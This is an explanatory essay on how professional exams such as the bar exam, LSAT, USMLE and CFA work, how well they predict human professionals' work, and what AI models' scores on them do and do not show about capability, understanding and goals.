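# What strong performance on professional exams shows about AI capability and goals

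## What professional exams are and how a score becomes a claim

Professional exams are standardised tests that control entry to occupations such as law, medicine and finance, or to the training for them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass many of these exams, often with near-perfect marks. People cite these results to support three different claims: that a model understands the subject, that it could do the profession's work, and that it has goals, in particular the profession's own aims. Examiners designed the tests to support conclusions about human candidates. Educational testing has a well-developed theory of how to judge whether the evidence supports similar conclusions about a model.

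### Admission tests, licences and certificates

Admission tests select people for training. US law schools use the LSAT, a test of reading and reasoning that requires no legal knowledge, and US medical schools use the MCAT, which covers science and critical reading. Spain's MIR exam ranks people who already hold a medical degree for posts in specialist training. Licensing exams are for trained candidates, who must pass them before they can legally practise. Future US lawyers sit a bar exam, and future US doctors sit the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of three exams called Steps. Certificates are usually voluntary. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme sets three levels of exam for investment professionals, but the law does not generally require them to hold the charter. Some certificates do work as licences. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) note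 in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* that this is true of teacher certification, which is compulsory.

The purpose of an exam limits what a score on it can mean. An admission test has to rank applicants, while a licensing exam only has to set the minimum competence needed to protect the public. Michael Kane explained this in *The Role of Licensure Tests*, published in The Bar Examiner when he was director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), the nonprofit that writes bar exam questions for most of the United States. He wrote that licensing does not aim to rank candidates by the quality of service they will give, and that mastery above the required level does not necessarily lead to better work. A bar exam percentile, such as the one OpenAI published for its model GPT-4 in 2023, is therefore a ranking drawn from a test meant to set a minimum.

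### The parts of the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) is a common version of the bar exam whose score candidates can transfer between participating states. The weights and times below come from The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* and SMU's guide for law students, *Uniform Bar Examination*.

| Part | Task | Time | Share of score | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 50% | NCBE |
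| Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) | 6 essays | 3 hours | 30% | The state |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical writing tasks | 3 hours | 20% | The state |

The MBE tests how well candidates apply legal principles to given facts in seven subjects, including contracts, torts, evidence and constitutional law. Each item (a question and its answer options) has one best answer, and the wrong options are called distractors. The MPT is the part most like office work. Candidates receive a file of documents about a fictional client and a small library of legal sources, and write a document such as a memo or letter. Because these sources supply the law, the MPT depends much less on memory than the other two parts. NCBE converts the written marks to the MBE's scale and reports a total out of 400.

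The NextGen bar exam is replacing the older bar exam, which NCBE has scheduled for the last time in February 2028. In July 2026, 2,640 people in 10 jurisdictions completed the first NextGen exam, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). Another 44 jurisdictions gave the older exam that month, as NCBE (2026) reported in September. NextGen covers seven skill areas, including legal research, client counselling and negotiation. It gives a single score between 500 and 750, with no separate mark for any type of question, so there will be no official NextGen score to compare with a model's result on multiple-choice questions alone.

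### What a licence requires besides the exam

Passing the exam is one of several conditions for a licence. Candidates usually also need an approved education and, in many professions, a period of supervised work. They also go through a character and fitness check, which Kane describes as a filter for people whose past conduct, such as a felony or a lie about a significant matter, marks them as a risk, rather than an attempt to identify especially good character. Once admitted, practitioners owe duties to their clients or patients, including confidentiality, and those who fail in these duties face discipline, lawsuits or the loss of their licence. The exam score covers none of these other requirements. The licensing system applies them separately to human candidates, whereas a model that passes the same exam has met only the exam requirement.

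Professions rely on written tests partly because it is difficult to assess candidates by watching them work. Kane recounts that the National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to develop a reliable bedside assessment of medical students. When two observers each rated the same student with a different patient, their ratings agreed no more than chance would predict. Licensing bodies therefore test a limited set of competencies whose absence would endanger the public. In Kane's example, a lawyer who doesn't know contract law is a danger to clients, though knowing it doesn't make someone a good negotiator. He calls these competencies "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective practice, which implies that a low score supports a firmer conclusion than a high one.

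### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It writes its output piece by piece, basing each piece on the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before answering. An agent takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as searching a database, running a program and editing a document. Most current agents are built around a language model. These distinctions affect how to interpret an exam result, because a model working from its training alone is taking something like a closed-book exam, while an agent with a search tool has an open book. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and many benchmarks consist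 of exam questions.

### Validity

An exam score is a count of points, and it becomes a claim when someone infers something from it. In *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, the assessment company No More Marking calls a score on its own "totally meaningless" and gives cheating as the obvious case. A candidate who saw the paper the night before may give the same correct answers as an honest one, but the answers no longer support the conclusion that the candidate knows the subject. Researchers can often test an inference without fully knowing how the model produced its answers, by changing the questions or by comparing scores with results on real tasks. No More Marking therefore goes too far when it argues that a model's exam pass tells us nothing useful until we know how the model achieved it.

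Testing specialists use the term validity for how well such inferences are supported. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose modern account of validity is the most influential, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test, and that scores depend on who is responding as well as on the questions. So decades of research on law graduates do not by themselves validate the same exam for a language model. The quality a test is meant to measure, such as competence to practise law, is its construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of it.

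Messick identified two ways that interpreting a score can go wrong. A test may be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, as a written exam misses a doctor's manner with a frightened patient. Or scores may reflect something outside the construct. He called one form of this "construct-irrelevant easiness", which occurs when clues in the wording let some people answer correctly without the relevant ability, or when some people are already familiar with the test material. Both could happen with an AI system whose training text may include old exam papers.

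Predictive validity is a narrower idea, referring to how well a score forecasts a later outcome, such as the quality of a doctor's care. The professional standards for testing in the United States avoid the term, and their chapter on *Validity* treats prediction as one of several types of evidence for a single overall judgement of validity. Still, a score might forecast good work for reasons nobody understands, or measure legal knowledge accurately but forecast little about the service clients receive.

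Researchers disagree over whether validity should be about inferences at all. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts his view with Messick's and reports the complaint that the inferential approach makes validity depend on so many considerations that it is hard to say where anyone has established it. (A nomological network is a theory of how a construct relates to other constructs and to things one can observe.) The practical difference for exam results is modest, but Borsboom's view raises more directly the question of whether a model's right answers have the same sort of cause as a lawyer's.

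### Kane's chain of inferences

Kane proposed treating the interpretation of a score as an argument whose steps can be written down and checked one at a time. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) gives the example of an algebra test used to place college students in either calculus or a remedial course. Using the test this way assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the relevant algebra, and that the pass mark is in the right place. It also assumes that the remedial course works, which the people giving the test may not have thought to check. Kane warned that such arguments tend to fail because of unstated assumptions like this one.

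Suppose a candidate answers 140 of the 200 MBE questions correctly. The argument from those answers to a career in law runs as follows.

1. From observed answers to a score. This needs a correct answer key, standard conditions and no advance sight of the questions.
2. From the score to the expected score on similar questions. This needs a sample of questions large and varied enough that another set would give much the same result.
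3. From the expected score to competence. This needs evidence that the questions cover what practice demands, and that candidates get them right by applying the law to the facts.
4. From competence to performance at work. This needs evidence from the work itself.

The chapter on *Validity* states that strong evidence for one part of an interpretation does not reduce the need for evidence for the other parts, and Margolis and colleagues add that the argument is only as strong as its weakest part. Testing organisations are good at the early steps of this argument, which depend on careful test construction and statistics. The step from a score to a claim about practice is much harder to support, even when the test-takers are people. Patient care depends on communication, teamwork and the patient's own cooperation, and someone who picks the right option on a test may still do something else on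 the ward.

For a language model, the early steps also need to be checked again. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, undermines the inference from a score to performance on similar questions. So does sensitivity to wording. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that AI systems often react strongly to small, harmless changes in their input, and argues that their behaviour does not fit the assumptions of tests designed for people. Exams also leave out some ordinary abilities that human candidates are assumed to have. A law graduate who can analyse a contract dispute on paper can presumably also notice that a client has left something out, and ask about it. A model's ability to do this would need separate evidence.

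Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter take this reasoning to its conclusion in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). They write that the understanding people need to pass the bar exam carries over to the job, whereas an AI's score measures only its performance on the exam. Their caution is reasonable, but their conclusion is too sweeping, because the carry-over can be measured. *LegalScope* (2026) compared models' scores on legal exams with their scores on real Chinese cases and found that the two correlate, although the models that did best on the exams did not always keep their rank on the cases. How much carries over, and to which tasks, has to be established case by case. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues similarly that, even with a well-supported claim about a model's capability, applying a benchmark result to practice requires further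 evidence.

### Capability, propensity and goals

Kane's chain has a place for the claim that a model understands the law and for the claim that it can do legal work. Understanding bears on the step to competence, since it concerns how the model reaches the right answers. The ability to do legal work comes at the end of the chain. The claim about goals has no obvious place in it, because goals concern a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, rather than its capabilities.

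A capability is what a system can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar philosophical definition, that a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has several options. A financial adviser may know which fund suits a client and still recommend the one with the higher commission, and the adviser's exam result would be the same whichever fund they recommended.

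Measurements of AI systems support this distinction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that models with similar capabilities differed predictably in task performance because of traits such as risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond their knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure will use dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour.

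Here, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances, including when it meets new obstacles. A professional aim is the end that a profession exists to serve, such as the patient's health or the client's lawful interests. Licensing systems rely on character checks, supervision and the threat of discipline, rather than the exam, to get practitioners to pursue these aims.

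### How strongly a score supports a claim

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(score | claim true) / P(score | claim false)

The ratio is the probability of the score if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds of the claim after seeing the score are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

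The figures in the following example are invented. "Competent" means able to do the profession's work, and half of each group is competent.

| Group | Competent who pass | Incompetent who pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Passers who are competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Models | 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 58% |

A pass raises the odds of competence from even to 9 to 1 for people, but only to 1.4 to 1 for models, although competent models pass more often than competent people do. The whole difference comes from incompetent models that pass anyway, either because they memorised the answers or because they have the tested knowledge but lack something else the job requires. Examiners recognise the same problem with human candidates. Margolis and colleagues observe that if a layperson could pass a licensing exam by looking up the answers with no time limit, nobody's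 result on it would mean anything.

In the same example, a fail would be informative. Only 2% of competent models fail, compared with 30% of incompetent ones, so a fail shifts the odds to 15 to 1 against competence. A better test can also raise the ratio for a pass. If new questions cut the pass rate of incompetent models from 70% to 20% and kept the rate for competent models at 98%, the ratio would rise from 1.4 to 4.9.

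The ratio also depends on the claim. The same pass may be good evidence that a model knows contract law but weaker evidence that it can advise a client. If a model would score just as well whether or not it tended to act in clients' interests, the ratio for the claim that it tends to do so is 1, however high the mark.

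## How well the exams predict the work of human candidates

Researchers have followed people from an exam into law school, a law office or a hospital to see how well their scores predicted what they did there. Many of these studies report a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a straight line through the data doesn't help predict the outcome from the score, and at 1 it predicts the outcome exactly. The square of r is the share of the variation in the outcome that the score accounts for, so when r is 0.4, the score accounts for 16%. These studies of people give a baseline for interpreting AI results.

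### The LSAT and first-year grades

The best-documented link is between LSAT scores and grades in the first year of law school. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the test, compares the two every year. LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.42 for the latest study, which covered 154 schools and, at most of them, three successive entering classes. The average correlation with first-year grades was 0.24 for undergraduate grades alone and 0.50 for undergraduate grades and LSAT scores combined. The correlation for LSAT scores alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.61 across schools.

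First-year grades come largely from written exams, so the correlation mostly shows that one test predicts results on others. LSAC estimates that the correlation would be 0.60 if it could be measured for all applicants, not only the students who enrolled.

### Range restriction

The gap between 0.42 and 0.60 comes from range restriction, the loss of correlation when researchers see only part of the range of scores. It affects licensing exams severely because people who never pass don't go on to practise. As an invented example, suppose eight candidates sit an exam with a pass mark of 60, and someone could rate the work of all eight, including the four who fail.

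| Exam mark | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work rating | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Across all eight candidates, the correlation between exam scores and work ratings is 0.62. Those who passed average 5.5 for their work, and those who failed would have averaged 3.5. But a real researcher could rate only the four who passed, and the correlation among them is 0.20, which makes the exam look nearly useless.

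The research organisation AccessLex ran a larger version with 5,000 simulated law students. Its *Understanding the Impact of Range Restriction on LSAT Correlation Studies* reports a correlation of 0.45 between LSAT scores and grades for the full group. The correlation falls to 0.19 when the school admits only people who scored 155 or more, and to 0.14 when it also fails to attract anyone who scored above 165.

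Statisticians can estimate what the correlation would have been without the selection. The usual formula, known as Thorndike's Case II, is:

corrected r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the observed correlation and u is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those observed. If u is 2, an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.38. The formula assumes that the same straight-line relationship continues below the pass mark, with the same scatter around it. Nobody can check this directly for a licensing exam, because nobody has seen candidates who scored below the pass mark at work.

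A ceiling on scores also makes them less useful for prediction. LSAC reports that undergraduate grades have risen and bunched together, which makes it hard to tell strong applicants apart. AI models that all score close to full marks are hard to tell apart for the same reason.

### Lawyers

In *Identification, Development, and Validation of Predictors for Successful Lawyering* (2008), law professor Marjorie Shultz and psychologist Sheldon Zedeck tried to predict how well people would perform as lawyers, rather than what grades they would get. To establish what makes a good lawyer, they first interviewed lawyers, students, judges and some clients, and arrived at 26 factors, including writing, negotiation, listening and integrity. They then collected more than 700 examples of better and worse conduct and used them to build a rating scale for each factor. They invited 15,750 students and graduates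 of two Californian law schools to take part, and 1,148 did. The ratings came from supervisors, colleagues and the participants themselves.

The LSAT predicted first-year grades in this sample about as well as it does nationally, with a correlation of 0.42, but it predicted lawyering far less well. In a presentation of the results, *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*, Shultz and Zedeck reported that LSAT scores correlated with only 8 of the 26 factors. The highest correlation was 0.15, and two of the eight were negative. In *Do high LSAT scores and high college grades help – or hurt – lawyers?*, Ellmann (2011) examined the detailed tables. Among graduates, higher LSAT scores went with better ratings for analysis, legal research and writing, but worse ratings for networking and community service. Graduates with higher scores also rated their own integrity lower, while their colleagues rated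 it higher.

Range restriction must explain part of this, since both schools selected students partly by LSAT score. Noise in the ratings explains another part. If half the variation in a set of ratings is noise, a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.21. But noise would lower the correlations for any predictor, and a questionnaire about people's past experience still reached correlations in the 0.20s and 0.30s with 24 of the 26 factors. So the LSAT seems to miss much of what these raters valued. The evidence from current students is less clear. Ellmann notes that the LSAT was the clearest predictor of their ratings when Shultz and Zedeck analysed all the tests together.

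No one had done a similar study of the bar exam until recently. In *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Scott, Goggin and colleagues (2024) obtained the first-attempt scores of lawyers who sat the Nevada bar exam between 2014 and early 2020. Of the 1,414 lawyers they approached, 524 gave usable replies. Each could nominate two supervisors, two peers and a judge, who rated the lawyer from 1 to 5 on Shultz and Zedeck's factors. The table shows the change in rating associated with a score one standard deviation higher, as a percentage of five points, adjusted for age, sex, race and time since the exam.

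| Score | Self | Peers | Supervisors | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam | +1% | 0% | +2% | +4% |
| Multiple choice (MBE) | +2% | 0% | +2% | +3% |
| Practical tasks (MPT) | 0% | 0% | 0% | +3% |
| Nevada essays | +1% | 0% | 0% | +3% |
| Ethics essay | 0% | −1% | +1% | +2% |

Scott and colleagues concluded that the exam does not meaningfully predict effective lawyering. Nevada Lawyer (2023), the state bar's magazine, had already described the relationship for the MBE as "negligible, although positive". The percentages somewhat understate the relationship. Nearly all ratings fell between 3 and 5, so the judges' 4%, or 0.2 of a point, is a tenth of the range in use. The lawyers also chose their own raters, who were probably generous. Even so, exam results alone explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, a correlation of about 0.35. The practical tasks resemble office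 work, but they predicted the ratings no better than the multiple-choice questions did.

Two further findings complicate Kane's point that examiners learn more from a low score than from a high one. Of the participants, 84 had failed at the first attempt, and about half of these received ratings at or above the average. All 84 passed later, though, perhaps after learning what they had lacked. Scott and colleagues also describe an experiment by Foster (2021), who gave a simulated MBE to 16 practising lawyers with "super lawyer" status. None passed, and those with the longest careers answered fewer questions correctly. The sample is tiny and the lawyers had nothing at stake, but good lawyers can evidently lose exam knowledge that their own work does not require.

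Studies of professional discipline are more favorable to the exam. Scott and colleagues cite Kinsler (2017), who studied 7,256 Tennessee lawyers and found that the rate of discipline was twice as high among those who needed two attempts to pass as among those who needed only one. They also cite Anderson and Muller (2019), who concluded that lowering California's pass mark would noticeably increase discipline there. But discipline is a crude measure of quality. Only about 0.25% of US lawyers were disciplined in 2019, and discipline falls mostly on lawyers in solo or small practices, whose clients are more likely to complain.

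### Doctors

In medicine, exam scores can be compared with a more objective outcome, whether patients survive. Norcini and colleagues (2023), in *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care*, matched the USMLE scores of 1,765 doctors to 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019. The patients had heart failure, a heart attack, a stroke, pneumonia or chronic lung disease. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 5.5% lower odds that the patient died in hospital (95% confidence interval: 1% to 10%). Stays were also about 1% shorter, a difference that Norcini and colleagues considered too small to matter.

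High scorers' patients might die less often because high scorers get jobs in better hospitals. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data with a model that gives each hospital and each doctor a separate baseline death rate. The reduction in the odds of death stayed at 6%, which makes hospital quality a less likely explanation. About 2.7% of the patients died, so the difference amounts to between one and two deaths per 1,000 patients. The research came from within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in the exam's reputation.

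Abulela and colleagues also estimated that differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variability in mortality, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Most of the rest came from differences between patients, so even a perfect test of doctors would predict individual deaths poorly.

Studies of board certification, a qualification that specialists earn after residency, also link higher exam scores to lower patient death rates. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *High board exam scores linked to reduced patient deaths*, a score in the top quarter went with an 8% lower death rate within seven days. A later study in JAMA Internal Medicine, which used scores from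 a continuing knowledge assessment, also found an 8% difference between the top and bottom quarters, or 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospital stays, as reported by Almanac, a publication on continuing medical education.

Gray and colleagues found no such link for the ratings that supervisors had given the same doctors during residency, even the ratings of medical knowledge. The legal studies also use ratings to measure good work. If ratings can miss differences that affect whether patients live, the weak results in law may partly reflect weak ratings. But the legal studies used a different kind of rating, and none measured an outcome as clear as survival that could test this explanation.

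Written exams predict only some aspects of a doctor's work. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed 3,424 Canadian doctors who took a practical exam between 1993 and 1996. The exam scored how they talked to patients, took a history and carried out an examination. The researchers then counted the patient complaints, up to 2005, that regulators investigated and judged worth keeping on file. A communication score two standard deviations lower was associated with 1.17 more such complaints per 100 doctors a year, a 38% increase, according to Patient Care's *MDs with Poor Communication Skills Prime Targets for Patient Complaints*. Multiple-choice scores were associated with complaints overall, but Wellbery notes in *Tips from Other Journals* that they were not associated with complaints about communication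 or quality of care.

### Why a modest correlation can support a licence

An exam that only weakly predicts the quality of candidates' work can still improve a licensing body's decisions across thousands of candidates. Suppose that exam scores and quality of work both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.30, and that half the candidates pass. Then 60% of those who pass will do better work than the median candidate, compared with 40% of those who fail. At a correlation of 0.60, the figures are 70% and 30%. Small differences in risk also add up when a doctor treats patients for decades.

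The exam matters most at the bottom of the range, where licensing bodies set the pass mark. Wellbery reports that the communication scores Tamblyn studied predicted complaints especially well among the lowest scorers. Licensing bodies also don't rely on the exam alone. The case for using exams to license people is stronger in medicine than in law. In response to doubts about the state's bar exam, Nevada's Supreme Court approved a new licensing process in May 2025 that includes supervised work with clients (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*).

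### Abilities that the exams take for granted

All these studies measure differences between people, so they cannot detect the effect of an ability that everyone in the sample has. Every doctor in Pennsylvania could presumably remember in the afternoon what a patient had said that morning. That ability therefore explains none of the difference in patient death rates between high and low scorers, although no doctor could work without it. Lawyers vary in how well they do the fact finding, questioning and listening on Shultz and Zedeck's list, but even a law graduate who is poor at interviewing can ask a client a question. The correlations describe what a higher score adds for people who already have these basic abilities.

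Three of these abilities show where the inference breaks down for a language model:

- **Remembering yesterday's meeting.** This assumption fails outright for a model on its own, which carries nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers can add a system that saves notes and puts them back in front of the model, but the exam score contains no information about how well that system works.
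- **Noticing that a document is missing.** Exam questions normally supply the facts that the answer requires, so a model can earn full marks without ever checking whether a file is complete.
- **Asking the client a question.** A multiple-choice exam rewards an answer to every item and gives no credit for a request for more information, so a high score is no evidence that a model would ask.

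## What AI models have scored, and how the scores were calculated

The best-known exam result for an AI model dates from March 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, scoring around the top 10% of candidates. Its score was about 297 out of 400, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the Uniform Bar Examination. That result, like those of newer models, depends on how the researchers presented the questions, who marked the answers and which people they compared the model with.

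### GPT-4's bar exam score

GPT-4's bar exam score comes from a 2024 paper by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. Two of the four authors worked for Casetext, a legal AI company. For the multiple-choice part, the researchers used a full-length practice exam of past questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's training data did not contain them. GPT-4 received one question at a time, with no worked examples, and averaged 75.7% over repeated runs. The student average was 68%, and an early version of ChatGPT got 49.2%. GPT-4 did best on contracts (88.1%) and worst on civil procedure (61.1%), and it scored below the student average in torts and constitutional law.

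The essays and practical tasks came from the July 2022 exam, with the essay questions lightly reworded. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 one part of a question at a time, because it then wrote more detailed answers. Human candidates receive the whole question and have to divide their time between its parts. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, agreed on the marks, using good answers by real candidates as a guide.

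| Part | GPT-4's result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MBE) | 75.7% correct | 157 of 200 |
| Essays (MEE) | 4.2 out of 6 | 84 of 120 |
| Practical tasks (MPT) | 4.2 out of 6 | 56 of 80 |
| Total | | 297 of 400 |

OpenAI's figure of 298 has one more point for the multiple-choice part.

The written points match a simple percentage, since 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and 70% of 120 is 84. In a real exam, converting the written marks to the MBE's scale gives them the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores. The number of points a mark of 4.2 earns then depends on how well the other candidates wrote, so GPT-4's 140 written points could have been higher or lower.

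The multiple-choice result has held up well. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, repeated that part of the exam 50 times and got an average of 75.6%. The score depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when he wrote only "Please answer the following question" above each item, and 79.5% when he added sample questions with explained answers. Those results are worth about 150 and 164 points on the exam's scale.

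### The dispute over the essay marks

Martínez had more serious doubts about the written half. Official graders are trained and work from detailed guidelines for each question. Before they start, they also mark 30 anonymous sample essays until they agree on the marks. The two authors who marked GPT-4's answers reported no such guidelines or training, and they knew a model had written the answers. They used published answers from Maryland's examiners as a guide, but these were a loose standard too, because the examiners release them as examples of successful work without their marks.

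Katz and colleagues accept that they could not reproduce the official process. They say they marked conservatively, and that other people who assessed a selection of the answers rated them at least as highly. They also published all of GPT-4's answers so that readers could judge them. The outside assessments partly reassure us about bias, but those assessors had no official guidelines either.

The conclusion that GPT-4 passed holds despite the dispute. Most UBE states require no more than 270 points, so the essay marks would have to be 28 points too high for GPT-4 to have failed there. Its rank on the written half of the exam is much more sensitive to marking errors. According to Martínez, taking nine points off the written score would lower GPT-4 from about the 48th percentile to the 31st among July candidates.

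### One score, four percentiles

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower. NCBE does not publish percentiles for the UBE, so the claim about the top 10% rested on an unofficial conversion. An early draft by Katz and his co-authors mentioned it in a footnote, and the figure matches a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

Most law graduates first take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The typical February candidate scored about 264 on the UBE, compared with 282 in July. Martínez kept GPT-4's score as reported and compared it with other groups.

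| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

All of these ranks are estimates. For first-time candidates, he assumed that scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, taken from NCBE's figures, and he worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. A score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, higher than 62% of the group.

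To get the rank among those who passed, he removed everyone below the pass mark:

rank among passers = (F(s) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c))

Here F(s) is the share of all first-time candidates who scored below the model, and F(c) is the share who scored below the pass mark. With a pass mark of 270, F(c) is 0.31, so GPT-4's rank is (0.62 − 0.31) / 0.69 = 0.45, or the 45th percentile. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th, but his table gives that rank for a score of 300.

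The 15th percentile for the written parts is the roughest of these estimates. Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, as if they had all failed the exam, but a candidate can make up for weak essays with a strong multiple-choice score. Some candidates who passed therefore had written scores below 135, so GPT-4's true rank among those who passed is probably somewhat higher.

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism and told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that they considered the 90th percentile conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have set back students' learning. These are reasons to think the score was too low or that later candidates were weaker. They don't explain why a group made up largely of people who had already failed should represent candidates in general, and on that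 point Martínez has the better argument.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. Whether GPT-4 could pass the exam depends only on its score and the pass mark. Testing the claim that it beats most new lawyers requires comparing it with people who passed, and it ranked slightly below the middle of that group. Even this rank is weak evidence of legal ability, because candidates have no reason to prepare to score far above the pass mark. The rank for a given score can also change from year to year. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) shows that the same score on Spain's MIR exam earned a markedly better rank in 2024 than in 2023.

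### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later models have done much better than GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 163 on the LSAT, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that a later model scored a perfect 180. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of several models on one professional qualification. It tested nine models on 980 questions from mock exams for all three levels of the CFA programme. The Level I and II questions were all multiple choice, with three options each, and came from the CFA Institute's practice material. Level III combines multiple-choice questions with written answers about investment cases, and its questions came from AnalystPrep, a commercial test-preparation company.

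The table gives the percentage scores of GPT-4 and the six newer models when the researchers told them to reason step by step.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Grok 4 | 95.9 | 86.4 | 78.0 | 80.2 |
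| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0 | 92.0 | 80.3 | 92.0 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest score on Level I (97.6%) and GPT-5 had the highest on Level II (94.3%), both when answering without writing out their reasoning. All six newer models passed every level under pass marks that the researchers took mostly from earlier studies. The pass mark for Level III was an average of 63% across the two parts, which GPT-4 just missed.

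The written scores are less certain than the others because another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, marked the answers. It had a reference answer and a marking scheme for each question, but Patel and colleagues warn that automated markers tend to favour long answers and can miss subtle errors in logic. Claude Opus 4.1's written score rose from 73.4% to 79.0% when the researchers told it to explain its thinking, and some of that gain may reflect longer answers rather than better ones. The choice of questions and model version can matter even more. GPT-4o scored 46.2% on written Level III questions in an earlier study but 66.7% in Patel and colleagues' study, which used newer mock exams and, they believe, an improved version of the model.

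Ethics was the weakest subject for most of the newer models at the first two levels. On Level II, they got between 17% and 46% of the 24 ethics questions wrong but made no mistakes in quantitative methods or economics. A model can get an ethics question wrong by being too strict. In one example, an analyst and his supervisor built an investment tool in their own time. They offered it to their employer, who had no use for it, then sold it elsewhere and reported the sale. GPT-5 answered that both men had breached the professional standards, but the correct answer was that neither had.

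Patel and colleagues' results support the claim that the models know most of what the first two levels test, but not their broader conclusion that the models have surpassed the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level financial analysts.

Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and other law professors at the University of Maryland made a stricter comparison with people by giving their own final exams to AI models and grading them on the same curve as their students. In 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 received grades from A+ to B. When they repeated the experiment in 2026, GPT-5.5 received two A+s and nothing lower than a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* The professors called this a good performance but "far short of superhuman", and suggested that progress on law exams may be levelling off.

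Here the people who set the exam also marked it, and the comparison group was a class that had taken the same course. But the professors acknowledge that a few exams each year are too small a sample to establish a trend. They also attribute o3's lowest grade, in administrative law, to its knowledge cut-off, because the Supreme Court had since overruled *Chevron*, a central case in the subject. They attribute its second-lowest grade to human error.

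### Ceiling effects

The top four models' scores on the CFA's Level I show a ceiling effect, meaning they bunch together near the maximum. These models made between 16 and 22 mistakes in 540 questions. On the written part of Level III, their scores were spread over 20 percentage points, and they ranked in a different order. GPT-5 came second on Level I and last of the six newer models on the written questions.

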